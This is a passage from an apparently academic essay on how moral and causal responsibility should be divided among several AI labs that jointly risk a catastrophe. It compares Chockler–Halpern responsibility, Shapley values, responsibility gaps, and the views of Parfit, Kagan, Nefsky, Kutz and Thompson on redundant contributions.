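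The two measures can also differ when labs are not alike. Suppose lab A's agents can bring down a power grid alone, lab B's and lab C's can do it only together, and all three attack at once. Each lab is one change away from being decisive, so all three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But A would become decisive if either B or C held back, whereas B and C would each become decisive only if A held back. According to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), the degree of responsibility depends on the fewest changes needed and ignores how many different sets of changes would work. The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the labs could join the attack, so it gives A 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

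| All the labs go ahead, and the harm requires | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five labs | 1/5 each | 1/5 each |
| Any three of five labs | 1/3 each | 1/5 each |
| All five labs | 1 each | 1/5 each |
| Lab A, or labs B and C together | 1/2 each | A 2/3, B and C 1/6 each |

The Shapley value is useful for dividing a bill because the shares always add up to the total. But it does not distinguish a lab that could have prevented the catastrophe on its own from one that could not. When the harm requires all five labs, any one of them could have prevented it, so calling each lab "a fifth responsible" seems to understate its responsibility.

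*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper about databases, warns against treating the Shapley value as the only correct measure. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing wealth satisfies certain axioms, but those axioms may not be right for dividing responsibility. One of them requires the shares to add up to a fixed total, so anyone who thinks that five people can each be fully responsible for a death will reject it.

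Even with that axiom, somebody has to decide how large the total is. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) defines it as the probability of the harm given what everyone did, minus the lowest probability they could have achieved together. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Braking would have stopped the first car with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the total to share is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. The first car's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because braking was more likely to stop the first.

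This method partly accommodates the replacement excuse. Suppose five labs each do enough to make a catastrophe certain, but an outside developer had a 30 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe whatever the five did. The five labs then have 0.7 of the responsibility to share, or 0.14 each. But this calculation treats the outsider's conduct as a fixed background risk. If we count the outsider as a sixth agent that could also have stopped, the total returns to 1 and each of the five labs bears 0.19. So a lab can reduce its share by pointing to a danger that nobody could have prevented, but much less by pointing to another developer that could have held back.

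### When one lab strikes first

In the late-arrival case, lab A's agents black out the grid at 9:00, and lab B's arrive at 9:05 to find it dead. B has degree 0 on Chockler and Halpern's measure because it is not a cause. A's degree is 1 if we may imagine a case where A doesn't attack and B does, but B's agents never reach the working grid. If we rule that out as unrealistic, the blackout depends on A only when we also imagine B not attacking, and A's degree falls to 1/2.

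Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, would hold A and B equally responsible. They compare the case to two assassins who shoot at the same time without knowing about each other, and argue that we would hold both responsible no matter whose bullet arrives first. Beckers disagrees. He thinks the slower assassin is blameworthy for shooting but not responsible for the death. On his view, a lab in the slower assassin's position could have to answer for recklessness but not for the catastrophe.

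The choice between definitions also matters when a follower builds a dangerous system only because a leader does. Chockler and Halpern based their measure of responsibility on an older definition of causation that lets us change other facts as well as hold them fixed. Under that definition, the follower is a cause with degree of responsibility 1/2, and the leader has degree 1. According to *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Halpern later adapted the measure to his newer definitions. Under his 2015 definition, the follower isn't part of any cause, so its degree is 0.

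### What the lab believed

A lab rarely knows how many rivals will build dangerous systems. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will be the only lab to build a system that causes a catastrophe, and a 50 percent chance that four rivals will build equally dangerous ones. Its degree of responsibility would be 1 in the first case and 1/5 in the second, so its degree of blame is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.6.

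An agent's degree of blame can differ from its degree of responsibility. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, yet each has degree of blame 1/10.

A lab can therefore lower its blame by being more confident that others will go ahead. If the lab in the example were 90 percent sure that its four rivals would build such systems, its degree of blame would be 0.28. If it were certain, its degree of blame would be 0.2, so with four equally dangerous rivals this excuse can reduce blame by at most four fifths. This also gives labs an incentive to think badly of their rivals. Chockler and Halpern's remedy, which should also apply to a lab's predictions about its rivals, is to ask what an agent should have believed as well as what it did believe. A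 doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects might have a degree of blame of 0 given his own beliefs, but a high one given the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature.

Beckers proposes a different measure, which adds two quantities. One is how much the agent believed its act raised the chance of the harm. The other is how much the agent believed its act raised the chance of its being a cause of the harm, multiplied by a weight, α. Suppose labs A and B each build a system that is certain to cause a catastrophe. A thought there was a 10 percent chance that B would build one, and B thought there was a 90 percent chance that A would. A's score is 0.9 + α and B's is 0.1 + α.

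A lab that was certain its rival would go ahead gets a score of α alone, where α expresses how much it matters to avoid being a cause when one cannot prevent the harm. Anyone who accepts the replacement excuse would set α at zero. Beckers does not fix its value, so the formula makes the disagreement over the excuse precise without settling it.

### Measures that let everyone off

Some measures of responsibility give every redundant agent a score of zero. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) designed one such measure, in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, for robots and vehicles that move among people. It measures how much one agent's move shrinks the set of safe moves open to another, compared with the move people would normally expect. A car that leaves a cyclist half of the usual safe moves scores 0.5,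 and a car that leaves none scores 1.

The formula changes one agent's move and holds everyone else's fixed. Suppose two cars swerve at the cyclist at once, and either swerve alone would leave her no way to avoid a crash. If we replace the first car's move with a normal one, she still has no safe move because of the second car, so the first car scores 0. The second scores 0 for the same reason. Any measure that changes one agent at a time and depends only on the outcome will also give 0 to each of two labs whose systems would each make a catastrophe certain by itself.

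In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) start from the principle that people are responsible for a harm only if they could have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. In their example, two factories stand by a river where 15 kilograms of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish. If factory A has 20 kilograms and factory B has 10, and both dump everything, only A is responsible, because the fish would have lived if A had held back. If both have 20 kilograms and decide at the same time, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, so neither is responsible for their deaths. This is a responsibility gap, a case in which a harm results from agents' actions but, under a given theory, none of them is responsible for it.

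The gap shrinks if factory A decides first and B sees what A has done. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because B could have saved the fish. But if A dumps, neither is responsible for the deaths, because the fish will die whatever B does, and A could not have guaranteed their survival when B might have dumped. Jiang and Naumov then hold A responsible for the gap itself, because if A had held back, somebody would have been responsible for any dead fish. They call this second-order responsibility.

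With three such factories, it may be that nobody is responsible for the outcome and nobody is responsible for that lack of responsibility. The first factory to decide is then responsible only at the third order, for the fact that nobody is responsible at the second. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some order up to n. If five labs decided in turn and the first went ahead, it would be responsible at the fifth order.

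This is a good answer to a leading lab that blames the labs behind it, because it holds the leader accountable for removing their chance to prevent the harm. But the proof requires each agent to act once and to know what earlier agents chose. Labs make many decisions, often in secret and at about the same time, and the gap reappears if their decisions are simultaneous. Shi, whose work Jiang and Naumov build on, has a similar result for agents who act more than once, but it still requires a definite order of moves.

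We could instead hold groups responsible. If A holds back and then B and C both dump, B and C could have saved the fish by agreeing not to. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can then blame each other, whereas Jiang and Naumov's own approach makes B alone responsible at the second order. But for five labs that could talk to each other, a group's power to prevent harm may be what matters. Baier and colleagues look for the smallest groups that could prevent an event whatever everyone else did. If any one lab could cause the catastrophe alone, the only such group is all five. If it takes three labs, any three could prevent it by stopping, and if it takes all five, any one could. We can identify these groups before anything happens, so they are also a guide to whose agreement a pause would need.

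### Braham and van Hees's conditions

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees avoid the gap between the two factories by asking less of each agent. On their account, as Beckers sets it out, someone is responsible for an outcome under these conditions:

1. They had control over what they did.
2. Their act was a cause under the NESS test.
3. They believed that some other act would have made it less likely that they would cause the outcome.

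Two labs that each make a catastrophe certain both meet these conditions. Neither could have prevented the catastrophe, but each could have avoided being a cause of it by stopping. A lab meets the conditions even if it was sure its rival would go ahead. Beckers rejects an account he draws from Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner because it clears a whole firing squad. That account would also clear both labs if each was sure the other would go ahead.

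Nobody meets Braham and van Hees's third condition if everyone believes they have done what is least likely to make them a cause. So if five labs all had the same hidden flaw in their systems and each honestly believed there was no danger, none would be responsible. Labs have much less of an excuse if their own staff have told them that their models are dangerous.

Beckers objects that the third condition can excuse the wrong choice. In his example, two assassins each control one switch on a bomb, and the second thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first will turn his switch on. If the second leaves his own switch off, the bomb will explode only if the first turns his on. If the second turns his on, the bomb will certainly explode. But because of the wiring, the second has a 60 percent chance of being a cause of an explosion if he leaves his switch off, and only a 40 percent chance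 if he turns it on. Braham and van Hees's conditions therefore clear him for turning it on, even though this makes the explosion certain. Beckers instead gives making the harm less likely priority over avoiding being a cause of it.

Suppose three directors vote on whether a model has passed tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from control. Each director thinks it failed a different test and passed the other two. The model passes each test by two votes to one, so the board releases a model that every director thinks is unsafe. According to Jiang and Naumov, Braham and van Hees proved in 2018 that a procedure of this kind can avoid both responsibility gaps and what they call fragmentation only if one person decides everything. Fragmentation means, roughly, that different people are responsible for different parts of a decision and nobody is responsible for the whole. An industry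 board that voted on when labs could release their models might have the same problem.

### Whether numbers dilute responsibility

In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that someone who would have been fully responsible for a harm if they had acted alone can still be fully responsible, though not solely responsible, when others act with them. If five labs each knowingly build a system that is enough for a catastrophe, what each lab did, knew or intended does not depend on the other four. Yet a lab's score on both Chockler and Halpern's measure and the Shapley value would rise from 1/5 to 1 if the other four had never existed.

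A reasonable objection is that a lab whose agents placed one in a hundred thousand calls to a phone network surely did less than one whose agents placed half of them. Zimmerman can accept this, because the difference is in how much each lab did, not in how many labs there were.

Alex Kaiserman argues that the law should make wrongdoers liable to compensate for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it. This is compatible with Zimmerman's view, because how much people owe is a different question from how much blame they deserve. Two burglars who steal a painting together may each deserve full blame, but they need not each pay the owner its full price, because the owner has lost only one painting.

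If blame depends on the size of a causal contribution, it depends partly on luck. Sara Bernstein argues for this kind of moral luck in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* (2017), and also argues that the causal concepts we use to judge people conflict. Suppose a lab releases a model that helps terrorists start an epidemic. If the terrorists needed that model, the lab's degree of responsibility is 1. If, unknown to the lab, they had four other equally good models, it is 1/5. The lab's managers made the same decision in both cases. Anyone who finds this difference unfair has a reason to base blame on conduct and beliefs, and to use causal shares only for dividing costs.

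In *Causal Contributions and Liability* (2018), Victor Tadros asks whether the amount of harm we may do to people to stop a threat depends on how much they contributed to it, and he is sceptical that it does. A similar question arises when a government considers closing a lab. If closing it would prevent a catastrophe, it would be odd for the lab to object that it is only a fifth responsible for the danger. The government would care more about whether closing the lab would work, what it would cost and whether the lab was doing something wrong.

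### A catastrophe that nobody can pay for

Shares of responsibility are most useful when there is compensation to divide. Suppose, with invented figures, that five labs worth $1 trillion each are responsible for a catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage. A fifth of the damage is $20 trillion, so each lab would go bankrupt whether its share was 1/5 or 1, and the victims would recover at most 5 percent of their losses. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Kaiserman's principle might therefore be right about ordinary losses and still have no use in catastrophes like these.

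Dividing responsibility into shares can also lead labs to make bad decisions before the event. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and requires all five labs, each of which would lose 25 units by stopping. A lab that counts only its fifth of the harm compares 20 with 25 and goes ahead. All five do the same, although any one of them could have prevented 100 units of harm by giving up 25. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each lab degree 1 here, which leads to the right decision. But if any one lab is enough for the catastrophe, their measure also gives each lab 1/5, and five labs that discounted the harm this way would all go ahead.

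Zimmerman's view is that no lab may discount the harm just because others are involved. That seems right for a harm that nobody can repair, but it does not by itself settle what a lab should do if stopping alone would prevent nothing. Jiang and Naumov's approach puts pressure on whichever lab moves first, and Baier and colleagues' approach identifies which labs would have to stop together.

Braham and van Hees's conditions have a drawback when the stakes are this high. In the two-lab race described earlier, the careful lab could leave and cut its own chance of causing the catastrophe from 5 percent to zero, but this would raise the total risk from 20 to 30 percent. If it stayed and its system caused the catastrophe, it would be responsible under their conditions, even if it had stayed only to keep the total risk down. Beckers's order of priorities would excuse it, which seems better if nobody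 can undo or compensate for the harm, because a lab that leaves only to avoid responsibility makes everyone else less safe.

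## Wrongdoing without making a difference

A redundant lab may deny that it is to blame for a catastrophe even if it was one of the causes. We usually blame people for acting wrongly, so the lab's defence depends largely on whether an act can be wrong because of a harm that would have happened anyway. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, often using examples about guns, poison and chickens.

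### Harm compared with what would have happened

"Someone else would do it" is sometimes a good reason for not doing something. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that you can save either one man's life or another man's arm. If you don't save the life, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm, so you should save the arm. An AI safety researcher with two job offers could reason the same way and choose the post that would otherwise stay empty over the one an equally good applicant would take.

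Parfit therefore measures benefits and harms by comparison. An act harms people if they end up worse off than they would have been without it. This gives strange results in cases of preemption. If lab A's agents black out a city's power grid a day before lab B's would have, A deprives the city of only one day of electricity. If a lab causes a catastrophe three months before an equally careless rival would have done so, it counts as taking only three months of life from each victim, not the decades they would have had if nobody had built the system.

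A killer can even benefit his victim. In one of Parfit's cases, X tricks a man into drinking a poison that causes a painful death within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. By this measure, Y hasn't harmed the man, because Y spared him a painful death. X hasn't harmed him either, because Y would have killed him anyway.

We could instead compare the victim's condition with what it was before the act. But then a doctor who slowed an incurable disease would count as harming her patient, who is worse off after the treatment than before it. Or we could drop the comparison and say that harming people means causing them something bad, such as pain or death. On that view, A's attack harms the city if A is a cause of the blackout, so we would have to decide which test of causation is right. Surgeons would also harm most of their patients, and we would have to explain why surgery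 is permissible.

Parfit keeps the comparison, partly because of a variation on the poisoning case. In this version, Y can save another person's life only by doing something that will also kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it, since the man loses almost nothing, and calls X the real murderer.

A lab might compare itself to this second Y, arguing that its rivals endanger everyone anyway, so it may add to the danger for the sake of medical cures. But the man in the story has already drunk the poison, whereas no rival has yet made a catastrophe certain. Y is also the only one who can save the other person, but if a lab's rivals would build the same dangerous systems nearly as fast, they would presumably find the same cures nearly as fast. The lab can't discount the harm because it would have happened anyway and still take credit for the benefits.

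### Two shooters and the group they belong to

In Parfit's simplest case, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. By the comparative measure, neither harms him. Parfit finds it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly, and he thinks the mistake is to consider only the effects of each act by itself. He argues that an act that harms no one may still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y together harm the man, because he would have lived if both had acted differently. The same goes for the poisoner and the killer who strikes before the poison takes effect. So if five labs each build a system that is enough to cause a catastrophe on its own, each acts wrongly.

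Parfit defines the group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. It has to be the smallest because the man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire had nothing to do with his death.

Sometimes several groups are tied as the smallest that could have changed the outcome. Parfit imagines that four people can rescue some trapped miners by standing on a platform, and that five people stand on it. The rescue would have failed if any two had stayed away, so each of the ten possible pairs is a smallest group. Likewise, if five labs build dangerous systems and three systems are enough for a catastrophe, any three labs could have prevented it by not building theirs, so there are again ten smallest groups.

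The smallest group can also leave out the culprits. Suppose X and Y bought their guns from the only dealer in town. The man would have lived if the dealer had refused to sell, so the smallest group is the dealer alone. Similarly, if five labs all depended on one chipmaker, the smallest group would be the chipmaker alone.

We can solve both problems by counting everyone who belongs to at least one group with no superfluous members. X and Y form such a group, because neither could have saved the man alone, and the dealer is a group of one. Each of the five labs belongs to six of the ten trios, and Astaire still belongs to no such group.

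But this repair doesn't help with a lab that builds a dangerous system only because the leader has built one. If the leader had held back, the follower would have too, so the follower is superfluous in any group that includes the leader. Parfit can't easily change the rule to include the follower, because the same rule clears the Y who kills a poisoned man to save someone else, and that Y also acts only because of what X has done. So on Parfit's account, a lab that really is racing only because another lab is racing could escape blame, as could gang members who shoot only when their boss does.

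Parfit also needs to treat harms and benefits differently. He imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. This fills the cart, so another pint would only overflow. He concludes that someone who believes the group of helpers is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. He states this rule only for benefits. If it also held for harms, a gunman who knew that the other was about to fire would have no moral reason to hold back, and the shooters would escape blame after all. Most people would explain the difference by saying that a duty not to kill is more than a duty to keep deaths down, but a strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can't give that explanation.

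Frank Jackson replies in *Group Morality* (1987) that we need not trace the wrong back to each member, because a group can act wrongly even if none of its members does. Suppose everyone on a crowded motorway drives at 130 kilometres an hour when 100 would be much safer. A driver who slowed to 100 alone might cause a pile-up, so each driver is right to keep up with the others, though together they drive too fast. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan asks whether each member inherits the group's duty, and what members should do if it conflicts with their own. Jackson's view avoids both questions.

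Jackson's view fits the motorway case better than the shooting case, because a driver who slows down alone makes things worse, while a gunman who holds his fire does not. If a lab's exit would make things worse, as Anthropic claims about pausing alone, the view fits its case well. But five rival labs have no common management to answer for what they do together, so if only the group acts wrongly, there may be nobody to hold accountable.

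*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post that defends consequentialism, argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm, refusing to join in is pointless and the fault lies with the others. In its view, a moral theory has a problem only when people who all follow it successfully cause harm together. Five labs could do that if each could cause a catastrophe alone and all followed a theory that judges each act by its own effects. If all five go ahead, each acts rightly under that theory because its own restraint would have changed nothing. If all five hold back, each also acts rightly, because going ahead would have caused the catastrophe.

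Parfit argues that, in cases like this, someone who did the best thing possible given what others did may still have failed to do what they ought. They should have asked whether they belonged to a group that could have done better, and if they could have persuaded that group to do better, they ought to have done so. A lab's options therefore include trying to persuade the other labs, as well as building or leaving. Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, think that big companies and powerful governments should probably take more responsibility for the direction of AI than most individuals, because they can do more about it.

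### The chance of tipping the balance

Some harms build up from contributions too small to notice. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the current to each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit holds that each torturer acts wrongly if he knows what they are doing together and believes that enough of the others will take part. An AI company whose products add slightly to a harm that many companies cause, such as widespread disinformation, is in a similar position. On this account, the company's confidence that the others will carry on helps make its conduct wrong, so it can hardly be an excuse.

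Parfit is less sure about a torturer who acts alone on a day when the victims are already in pain from natural causes. The torturer presses his button, knowing that nobody will notice the difference and that he belongs to no group. Parfit is inclined to think the torturer acts wrongly, but many people disagree.

Kagan thinks we can condemn people in such cases without appealing to groups, and he denies that the torturers' buttons could all be harmless. If no press felt any different from the one before, a victim asked "Are you in pain?" after each press would answer "no" after the first, and so also after the thousandth. But by then the victim is in pain, so some press must make a difference that the victim can feel. Other harms depend on thresholds.

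Kagan's main example is a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. If he sells 67 in a day, no customer makes a difference, because he would also have ordered two crates if he had sold 66. If he sells exactly 75, every customer makes a difference, because with one fewer he would have ordered two crates instead of three. A customer who doesn't know at all how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance that the total will be a multiple of 25. Since 25 chickens are then at stake, the expected effect of buying a chicken is that one more chicken suffers. Kagan concludes that consequentialists should condemn the purchase if the suffering is greater than the pleasure of the meal. But he concedes that a customer who knew that exactly 66 others would buy a chicken would do nothing wrong by buying one.

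Suppose there are five labs and that three dangerous systems are enough to cause a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. A lab's decision determines whether the catastrophe happens only if exactly two of its four rivals go ahead. If each rival independently goes ahead with probability p, the chance of this is 6p²(1 − p)².

| Chance that each rival goes ahead | Chance that the lab tips the balance | Expected deaths from going ahead |
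|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.5% | 3 billion |
| 90% | 4.9% | 390 million |
| 99% | 0.06% | 4.7 million |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that Kagan's reasoning works only for people who know very little about their situation. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that each purchase leads, on average, to about one more shirt. But a buyer who knows the sales history knows there is almost no chance of exactly 18,001 sales, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Budolfson thinks the supply chain for chicken works in much the same way.

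Labs also know something about their rivals, and the table shows how much this matters. If all five labs went ahead, the average effect would be 1.6 billion deaths per lab. A lab that was 99 percent sure each rival would go ahead would have an expected effect about 340 times smaller, but that is still 4.7 million deaths, which no commercial gain could justify. Parfit similarly argues that nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. So Budolfson's objection may excuse someone who buys a chicken without excusing a lab.

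The figures depend on the assumption that the rivals decide independently. If all four always made the same choice, there would never be exactly two that went ahead, and the lab could make a difference only by influencing that choice.

Budolfson also objects to judging acts by their expected effects. Suppose farmers deliberately bred so many surplus chickens that no single purchase could affect their plans. Buying chicken would then be acceptable to a consequentialist, although the farmers were behaving even worse than before. Similarly, on this view, each new reckless lab that is enough on its own to cause a catastrophe makes the other labs more redundant, and so gives each of them a better excuse.

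But Budolfson doesn't think making no difference is always an excuse. Someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights, even if the others would have done the same damage without help. If a lab knowingly exposes people to a serious risk of death without their consent, its case seems closer to the assault than to the chicken example.

### Helping and being superfluous

The philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that all collective harms have thresholds. She also thinks that a tiny chance of making a difference, or a chance of making only a tiny difference, may give us a reason so weak that a small inconvenience outweighs it. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) sets out both objections. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that there must be either many very small effects or a few large ones, and that the expected effect is much the same in both cases.

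Nefsky proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as a vote can help a candidate who wins by thousands. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes contributions that make progress towards the outcome from superfluous ones. Asker explains that an act can help only if, when the agent acts, the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act in that way, and might happen partly because enough of them do.

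A lab that stops could therefore help prevent a catastrophe even if several others would also have to stop. It has a reason to stop as long as it is possible both that enough labs will stop and that too few will. It doesn't need to show that its own decision would determine whether the catastrophe happens.

The account gives no reason to act when the outcome is already settled. In Asker's example, passengers on a sinking ship bail out water with buckets. If they don't manage it in time, pumps that never fail will start and save the ship. Each bucketful may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it doesn't help, because the ship was safe anyway. Similarly, if a lab's rivals were as reliable as those pumps, and any one of them was enough to cause the catastrophe, the account would give the lab no reason to stop.

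Whether real rivals are like pumps depends on what "possible" means. If a firm intention to go ahead settles the outcome, two determined labs each make the other's restraint superfluous, and neither has this reason to stop, which is the problem of the two shooters again. If instead the outcome stays open for as long as the rivals' managers could still change their minds, a lab can almost never claim that its restraint would be superfluous.

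Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails by Nefsky's own standards, since it too cannot provide a weighty reason in all the cases it is meant for. A lab could admit that stopping might help but insist that its revenue or its staff's jobs matter more. Kagan's approach at least lets us weigh those interests against the risk, because it assigns a number of expected deaths to going ahead.

### The job that someone else would take

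Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, discusses the replacement excuse, such as when a scientist justifies taking a job in a chemical weapons laboratory by saying that somebody else would otherwise take it. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College lecture notes on the essay, Glover accepts that an act isn't wrong if it makes no difference, but thinks people are too quick to assume that their own acts make none.

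People who say their acts make no difference sometimes confuse a small share of a problem with no effect at all. In one of Glover's examples, bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes a single bean from each of a hundred plates. No villager would miss one bean, but each bandit has stolen the equivalent of a whole lunch. Glover thinks we should count each bandit's share as a fraction of the total harm. He treats cases with a sharp threshold differently, since a vote for a candidate who already has a majority adds nothing. A lab resembles a bandit if its products add to a slowly growing harm, and the surplus voter if any one of its four rivals would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

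Glover also considers side effects. A party that loses votes may look hopeless and lose more as a result, so an apparently useless vote can help slow its decline. He thinks people who refuse to go along with others "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". A lab employee who resigns might have this effect even if the company fills the post within a week.

Glover sees a danger in his own position, according to Pomona College. If people came to believe that harmful acts are fine when they make no difference, they would use bad arguments to excuse all sorts of terrible behaviour. One solution is to tell only a few people about the principle. That would be difficult for an AI company, which has to justify its actions to its staff, customers and regulators.

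Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) describes a case that resembles the position of a lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals. George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. Someone offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples, who will push the research faster. If only the consequences matter, George should accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop.

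Williams thinks many of us would doubt that this answer is right. In his view, each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, rather than for what other people do. A theory that tells George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful undermines his integrity.

Integrity gives George a reason to refuse even if refusing makes the outcome worse. But he would not necessarily deserve blame for accepting if he sincerely did so to slow the research down. Integrity also restrains only people with scruples. A founder who thinks AI could kill everyone would face George's problem, while one who thinks the danger is nonsense would not, so integrity can't fully explain what is wrong with a reckless lab.

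### Whether the lab would stop if its rivals did

Felix Pinkert, in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)* (2015), explains what is wrong with the two shooters by asking how each would have behaved in other circumstances. Given that Y fires, X's shot changes nothing, and vice versa. So a consequentialist who considers only what actually happened must conclude that both act rightly. But each does right only because the other was going to fire. Pinkert adds the requirement that agents would also have done the best thing if others had been willing to cooperate. X fails this requirement if he would have fired even if Y had put his gun away.

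On this view, a lab that goes ahead because its rivals will must be one that would hold back if they did. Outsiders can't observe this directly, but they can look for evidence. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors if all of them are careful counts in its favour, though it covers only the most powerful models. A lab that opposed every proposal for a joint slowdown would find it hard to claim that it kept going only because its rivals did.

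Five labs could all meet Pinkert's requirement and still cause a catastrophe together. Suppose each would stop if the others did, but wrongly believes that they would not. Such ignorance is realistic, as OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards suggests. Each lab meets the requirement because it is willing to cooperate. But a lab that never asked its rivals, or never made its own willingness public, has not done what it could, so it fails Parfit's duty to persuade the group.

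### Whether rivals take part in anything together

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective act are accountable for what they do together, however little difference their own part makes. He calls this the complicity principle. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had not flown. But each was doing his part in a common project, so on Kutz's view each is accountable for its result.

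Kutz's principle applies easily to the thousand torturers or a firing squad, but rival labs share no plan. Each would presumably be happy if the others gave up, and none builds its models as a contribution to a common project. Rivals can still act together, as two boxers do when they agree to a match and its rules, but labs haven't agreed to race. If five labs happened to cause a catastrophe through separate projects, they would be more like five motorists who pollute the same town, and the principle fits such cases less well.

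Labs sometimes act together, however. If several of them jointly lobbied against a law that would have prevented a catastrophe, each would be accountable for the result, even if the campaign would have succeeded without that lab. The same could be true of labs that agreed on a weak safety standard.

Kutz's principle is much harsher for people inside a lab. The OpenAI researcher who reasons that the company would go on without them shares a plan with their colleagues and intentionally does part of the work. On Kutz's view, if the project is wrong, it is no defence that another researcher would take the job. So the excuse may work for a company but not for its employees, who often have less power to change anything. The principle determines whether they are accountable, but how much blame they deserve would also depend on what they knew and how much they could do.

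Nefsky objects that participation accounts have trouble explaining why belonging to the group matters if the member's act makes no difference. If an airman's flight changes nothing for the people of Dresden, it's not obvious that their suffering gives him a reason to stay on the ground. A defender of Kutz could answer that the suffering makes the project wrong, and that people have a reason not to join in wrong projects. Anyone who thinks all such reasons must come from an act's effects on victims will not accept that answer.

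### When a redundant lab has an excuse

Suppose five labs without a common plan each build a system that is enough on its own to cause a catastrophe. Whether any one lab has an excuse depends on which account of wrongdoing we accept and on how sure it was that its rivals would go ahead.

| Account | The lab is certain that its rivals will go ahead | The lab thinks they might all hold back |
|---|---|---|
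| Kagan and Glover | Excused, unless going ahead has harmful side effects | Not excused if the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit |
| Parfit's group principle | Not excused, unless it goes ahead only because a rival did | The same |
| Jackson | Excused, though the five labs together act wrongly | Depends on the expected harm and benefit |
| Nefsky | No reason to stop if the catastrophe really is guaranteed | Has a reason to stop, which other reasons could outweigh |
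| Pinkert | Excused only if it would hold back if the others did | Depends on the expected harm and benefit, and on the same willingness |
| Kutz | Not accountable for what its rivals do, unless they act together | The same |
| Rights | Not excused if its own conduct violates people's rights | The same |

Several of these excuses require a lab to be certain how its rivals would react if it quit, and no lab is, because nobody has seen how they would. A lab that is merely confident has to weigh the harm it might do. With billions of lives at stake, even a small chance that its rivals would hold back is a strong reason to stop, unless stopping would increase the danger.

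## The problem of many hands and experiments on shared blame

A frontier lab acts only through its researchers, managers and directors. Each of them can say about their colleagues what the lab says about its rivals, that if they refuse to help train a dangerous model, someone else will do it. They can also say that no single person decides what the company does. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this difficulty in governments and called it the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

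### Blaming the boss, the organisation or the person

Thompson rejects the two usual responses to the problem, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the chain of command (hierarchical responsibility) or to blame the organisation as a whole, or everyone in it equally (collective responsibility).

Leaders can't control everything their subordinates do, and blaming them can end an inquiry too early. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) describes the familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers few consequences, and so cuts short the search for others at fault. The head of a lab could likewise apologise for an accident and keep the job, while the people who decided not to monitor the model never had to explain why.

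If we hold only the organisation responsible, either all its members are equally to blame or all are excused. An engineer who objected to a release in writing is then judged the same as the manager who overruled her. Thompson has no objection to fining or condemning an organisation, so long as that doesn't replace asking what individuals did. Individuals will bear many of the consequences anyway and will have to carry out the reforms.

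He argues instead for personal responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He thinks officials meet these conditions more often than they admit, and that we accept their excuses too easily.

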